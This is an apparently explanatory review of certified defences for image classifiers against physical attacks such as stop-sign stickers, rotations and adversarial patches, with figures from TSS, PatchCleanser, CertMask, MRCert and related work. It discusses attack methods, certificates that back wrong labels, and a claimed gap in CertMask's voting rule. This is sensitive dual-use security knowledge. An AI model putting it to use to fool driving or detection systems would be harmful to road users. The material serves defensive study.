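If a proof covers every angle from −10° to 10°, the predicted label stays the same whether the wind or an attacker tilted the sign. But the proof doesn't apply to physical changes that its model of the transformation leaves out. *TSS* models a brightness change as adding the same amount to every pixel, so even a faint shadow across half a sign is outside the certified range. Durand and colleagues likewise treat snow and lens flare as changes that rotation or camera movement cannot produce.

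Networks trained for certification resist some changes that their proofs don't cover. Li and colleagues took the *TSS* networks trained against a combination of blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast, and tested them on standard collections of about 20 simulated corruptions, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest strength. The table gives accuracy in %. AugMix is a training method that mixes several altered copies of each image.

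| Data | Undefended | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 53.9 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 18.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 |

On ImageNet, the gain over the undefended network is less than four percentage points, and AugMix, which offers no proof, does better. Slightly exceeding a certified range matters less. When Li and colleagues widened the brightness range on ImageNet from 40% to 50%, certified accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

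### How a certificate can back the wrong label

Let x be a photograph of a clean stop sign and x′ a photograph from the same spot after someone has added a sticker. A certificate for x covers the image φ(x, k) for every k in the range S. No rotation or brightness change of x produces the sticker, so the certificate does not cover x′.

A program could run the verifier again on x′. A successful proof would then establish that

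f(φ(x′, k)) = f(x′) for every k in S.

If the network wrongly labels x′ "speed limit", the proof shows that it will give that label at every angle in the range. Researchers would notice the mistake on a test set because they know the true label, but a car has no true label to compare with.

Successful physical attacks tend to produce images that are stable in this way. An attacker cannot control a passing camera's angle to the sticker, so methods such as expectation over transformation search for a pattern that works on average over many angles, distances and lighting conditions. The more consistently the pattern works, the more closely the altered image meets the verifier's condition.

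In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) used the geometric verifier DeepG to prove that a network gives a wrong label throughout a range of transformations. On a small CIFAR-10 network, they tested three combinations of changes drawn from rotation, scaling, shear, shifts, contrast and brightness. They obtained proofs for 82 of the 86 pairs of an image and a wrong label for which an ordinary attack had succeeded.

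Dimitrov and colleagues also found that an attack made with expectation over transformation can fail in part of a range of transformations even when its average success rate is high. In 24 ranges on MNIST, the attack worked on 95.5% of sampled transformations on average. They then looked only at the corner of each range closest to the original image, a region a tenth as wide as the full range in every direction. There the attack worked less than half the time in 14 of the 24 ranges, including nine where it never worked.

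A deterministic verifier could not certify the wrong label over such an entire range, because the label changes somewhere inside it. A smoothed classifier is more vulnerable because, like the attack, it relies on an average. If the random changes it averages over resemble those the attacker used, the wrong label can win a high vote share and therefore a large certified radius, just as the right label could.

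In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that they still looked natural but received pixel-noise certificates for the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, smoothed classifiers gave these images larger certified radii on average than unaltered photographs at all four noise levels tested. The certificates were still true, because every image within the radius got that same label. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out more generally that a certificate does not show whether an image is clean or adversarial, and warns that presenting certificates as protection may give users a false sense of security.

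IndivSPT, Fischer and colleagues' method for certifying an image that may already be rotated, reconstructs the possible unrotated originals. If a sign had a sticker when the camera photographed it, all of those originals will show the sticker too, so reconstructing them does not remove the attack.

### The size of a sticker

Some *TSS* certificates allow a little pixel noise on top of a rotation and a brightness change. The permitted noise has a length of 0.05, measured in the same way as the radius under pixel noise. A colour sticker of 20 × 20 pixels covers 0.8% of a 224 × 224 image and changes 1,200 values. If each changes by 0.5, half the distance from black to white, the length is

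√(1,200 × 0.5²) = √300 ≈ 17.3.

This is about 350 times the permitted noise. To stay within 0.05, the sticker could change each of its values by only 0.0014, about a third of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

Stronger smoothing cannot close the gap. Even with 100,000 votes, a radius of 17.3 would need noise with a standard deviation of at least 4.5, nine times the level at which the *TSS* rotation classifier lost much of its clean accuracy on ImageNet. A network may well resist many stickers, but a proof based on this measure of distance is not feasible.

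Whether a certificate covers projected light depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size. The *TSS* brightness certificate covers a uniform change of 0.4, whose length is about nine times that of the sticker. A beam that brightens only the left half of the image by 0.1 makes a much smaller change, with a length of 27, but the certificate does not cover it because the change is not uniform.

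### Training on adversarial rectangles

A sticker changes only a small, connected part of the picture. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) bases a training method on this property. For each training image, the program moves a grey rectangle across the picture to find the position where it raises the loss most. It then adjusts the pixels inside the rectangle to raise the loss further, and trains the network to label the result correctly.

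They compared this with training against pixel noise and with smoothing, using published attacks that place stickers on stop signs or patterned eyeglass frames on faces. The figures are approximate accuracies under the stronger versions of the stop-sign attack.

| Defence | Accuracy on attacked stop signs |
|---|---|
| Training against pixel noise, best version | under 50% |
| Smoothing with pixel noise, best version | slightly above 60% |
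| Training on rectangles | over 90% |

The rectangles covered about 5% of each image. Training on them lowered accuracy across all traffic signs only slightly, from 98.7% to about 95%. The stop-sign test used 40 images, so a result of 90% has a margin of error of about 9 points, but the lead over the other defences is much larger. On faces, the networks trained on rectangles were far more robust than those that used smoothing or were trained against pixel noise. Networks that used smoothing were less than 20% accurate against even fairly weak attacks, and those trained against pixel noise were less than 40% accurate against strong ones.

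All these attacks were digital. Wu and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on robustness to real stickers, because a real sticker also has to survive printing and changes of viewpoint. That reasoning is sound for the sticker, but physical conditions also change the rest of the photograph. A tilted, blurred sign is harder to classify even without a sticker, and Tramèr and Boneh found that a mixture of two weakened attacks can do more damage than either at full strength.

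### Proofs that hide the patch

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) introduced the first certified defence against an attacker who controls every pixel in a small region, called a patch. The defence used interval bound propagation, which limited it to small networks and images. A later method extended certificates to ImageNet, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 30%, took about a hundred times as long to classify an image, and certified only 13.9% of images against patches covering 2% of the picture, according to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021).

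*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) obtained much better results by covering parts of the image with blank squares, called masks. The masks overlap so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a 32 × 32 image and a 5 × 5 patch, 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, placed five pixels apart, are enough.

The program does not know which mask hides the patch, so it works in two rounds:

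1. It classifies the image under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask. If the answer stays the same throughout, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority label.

To certify a clean test image, the program checks that the classifier gives the right label under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 + 630 = 666 cases.

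Suppose someone adds a patch to a certified image, and let M be a mask that hides it. With M in place, the patched and clean images are identical, so the answer under M is correct. If all the first-round answers agree, they are therefore all correct. If they disagree, no wrong minority answer can pass the second round, because adding M as the second mask hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the answer under M passes, because the certificate covers every pair of masks that includes M. The program thus returns the correct label in every case.

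The proof places no limit on the colours in the patch, so printing, lighting and viewing angle can change how a sticker looks without affecting the guarantee, as long as the sticker still fits under a mask. This is a major advantage over certificates based on pixel distance.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second round with a different vote, which needs fewer evaluations. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is about traffic signs. The table gives the reported accuracies of the defended classifiers in %, with patch size as a share of the image. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results use a vision transformer, and the traffic sign results use a ResNet-50.

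| Data and patch size | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| ImageNet, 2% | CertMask | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | PatchCleanser | 98.7 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | CertMask | 98.8 | 96.4 |
| Traffic signs, 2.4% | PatchCleanser, ordinary training | 96.1 | 4.8 |
| Traffic signs, 2.4% | PatchCleanser, training with masks | 93.7 | 60.0 |

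The CertMask figures should be treated with caution because the published voting rule has a gap. The masks are arranged so that exactly k of them hide any given patch. If the answers disagree and some label appears exactly k times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. Suppose there are 36 masks and k is 6. The classifier gives the right label for the six masks that hide the patch, but the attacker can influence the other 30 answers. If one of those is also right and the remaining 29 share a wrong label, the right label appears seven times. Neither label appears exactly six times, so the program returns the majority label, which is wrong. Until a proof covers this case, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure for ImageNet.

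Traffic signs are difficult because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. Saxena and colleagues tested a small network with ordinary training and found error rates of about 3% with masks at the border and 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit images received a certificate.

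Training on images covered by random pairs of the same masks raised the certified share for the ResNet-50 from 4.8% to 60.0%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain, because the original PatchCleanser also trains its networks on partly covered images and the ordinary network here did not have that training. The defended network was 85.7% accurate against digital patches designed to fool the undefended one. An attack aimed at the defence itself might lower accuracy further, but it could not bring it below the certified 60.0% on these images.

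### When the image may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser computes its certificates from clean, labelled photographs, and Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to provide guarantees for individual images in the wild. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if a deployed program applies the same test to each image it receives, using the network's prediction in place of the true label.

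A patched image that fools the network provably fails the mask test if its clean original would have passed. The mask that hides the patch produces the same picture from both images, and the network gives that picture the original label. This differs from its label for the uncovered patched image, so the test fails. For these images, the mask test therefore never certifies the attacker's label, whereas a geometric certificate can be valid for an attacker's label. However, the program also cannot certify the label it recovers, even when that label is right.

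MRCert solves this by testing more masks at once. If an image fails the first test, the program looks for a mask under which the label stays the same no matter which two masks it adds, and returns that label. It issues a certificate if the label also stays the same when any three masks are added. The network must therefore recognise objects with up to four parts of the picture covered.

MRCert reached 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet images with adversarial patches 16 pixels wide, where an earlier leading method failed completely. The computation grows quickly with the number of masks; 36 masks would give 58,905 combinations of four. The theory also assumes that every input is either a clean image or a clean image with a patch of the permitted size, so the guarantee doesn't apply when someone covers half the sign.

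### Combining the two kinds of guarantee

A moving car photographs a stickered sign from many angles, so its classifier needs protection against both the sticker and the changes in viewpoint. A patch certificate holds for only one viewpoint. From another viewpoint, the clean sign would look different, and the masked predictions that supported the certificate might change.

In principle, existing tools could certify a network against a patch and a rotation together. Masking an image means multiplying some pixels by zero, which a verifier can treat as an extra layer in front of the network. If a geometric verifier proved all 666 masked predictions correct for every angle in a range, PatchCleanser's argument would apply at each of those angles. Super-DeepG takes 1.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for rotations within 10°, so 666 predictions would take about 21 minutes per image. The network would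 also have to be robust to rotation with two parts of the picture hidden, so probably far fewer images would be certified than for a patch or a rotation alone.

The patch defences of 2025 and 2026 described here do not attempt this. Lyu, Zhou, Saxena and their colleagues all certify against patches alone.

### Printed objects and real cameras

Attacks have been tested far more in the physical world than certified defences have. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that printed patches remained effective against object detectors when photographed and when placed in real scenes. Saxena and colleagues, by contrast, used only digital patches and left physical stickers to future work. It appears that no one has yet tested certified patch defences on printed objects.

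Such tests are hard to design well. *AdvScene* (2026) lists the conditions a printed patch must survive, including changes in distance, viewpoint and lighting, and camera sensor noise. Optimising a patch over random transformations helps it survive these conditions but does not measure how well it survives them. *AdvScene* therefore keeps one patch fixed and varies the conditions one at a time in a digital reconstruction of a real scene. The same procedure could show the distances and angles at which a defended classifier begins to fail.

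A camera also breaks the patch proofs' assumption that pixels outside the patch stay exactly the same. Lens blur spreads the edge of a sticker into neighbouring pixels, and image compression can spread it further. A slightly larger mask would hide both effects. Automatic exposure is harder to handle because a bright sticker can make the camera darken the whole picture, which no mask covers. The classifier would also need a guarantee for the brightness change.

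Blur raises a similar problem for transformation certificates. The *TSS* certificate covers Gaussian blur, which spreads each point equally in all directions. A moving camera instead smears the picture along its path, and it blurs nearby objects more than distant ones.

A sticker's size in pixels also changes with distance. If the camera's distance from the sticker halves, the sticker covers about four times as much of the whole picture and may no longer fit inside the mask. Cropping the picture to the sign first keeps the sticker's share roughly constant, but the defence then depends on another program finding the sign.

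### Detectors and video

An object detector finds the sign by drawing a box around each object and labeling it. It can fail by missing an object, misplacing a box or reporting something that is not there. Robustness is also defined differently for a detector than for a classifier. When the picture shifts three pixels to the right, a classifier should return the same label, but a detector should move its box by three pixels. A proof therefore has to compare the box with a target that moves with the transformation parameter.

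Most evidence for detectors comes from attack-based training. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on images that combined strong changes to small areas with faint noise over the whole picture. The noise was meant to prepare the detectors for patterned clothing, which covers much more of a person than a patch does.

They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. For detecting people, their network scored 60.2 against one kind of adversarial clothing pattern, 29.7 points above the best earlier defence, and 56.4 against another. These results come from image collections, one of them synthetic. The paper describes certified methods for detectors as slow and limited to very small changes.

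On video at 30 frames per second, PatchCleanser's full set of 666 masked images per frame would require almost 20,000 network evaluations every second. Lyu and colleagues name video as a possible extension of their method.

A sequence of frames could make an attack harder, because the sticker has to work from many positions as the car approaches. But nearby frames resemble each other, so their errors are not independent. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of frames, the chance of ten wrong frames in a row could be close to 10%, rather than the one in ten billion expected if errors were independent. Certifying each frame separately does not determine which figure is closer to the true probability.

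### From test images to new scenes

Fischer and colleagues distinguish a distributional guarantee, which is certified accuracy on a test set, from an individual guarantee, which a program computes for each image as it arrives. Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0% of 2,000 traffic sign images. For further images of the same kind, that percentage has a margin of error of about 2 points. The margin does not apply to signs from another country or to photographs from a different camera.

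An individual certificate avoids the sampling problem, but the label it certifies can still be wrong, for example on a kind of sign the classifier has never seen.

### Why bounded guarantees may still be worth having

Aircraft cameras vibrate, shift on their mounts and are exposed to changing light on ordinary flights. Cohen and colleagues, who built Super-DeepG, present robustness to small geometric changes as a requirement for normal operation, and their argument does not involve stickers. They want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, and they treat robustness as one of several safety properties such a system must have.

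Durand and colleagues argue that regulated industries need formal guarantees under foreseeable operating conditions. Engineers can measure those conditions for a camera mount. If the mount never tilts by more than 1°, a proof covering every angle within 1° rules out tilt as a cause of a changed label on the certified images. This requires no assumption about an attacker.

Even when nobody chooses the angle, it takes about three million random tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on one image is at most one in a million. A deterministic proof rules out all such failures for that image. Cohen and colleagues reject smoothing for their purpose because it does not provide a deterministic guarantee.

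Durand and colleagues could certify their runway classifier on only a small minority of test images, so a safety case would currently need separate evidence for the rest.
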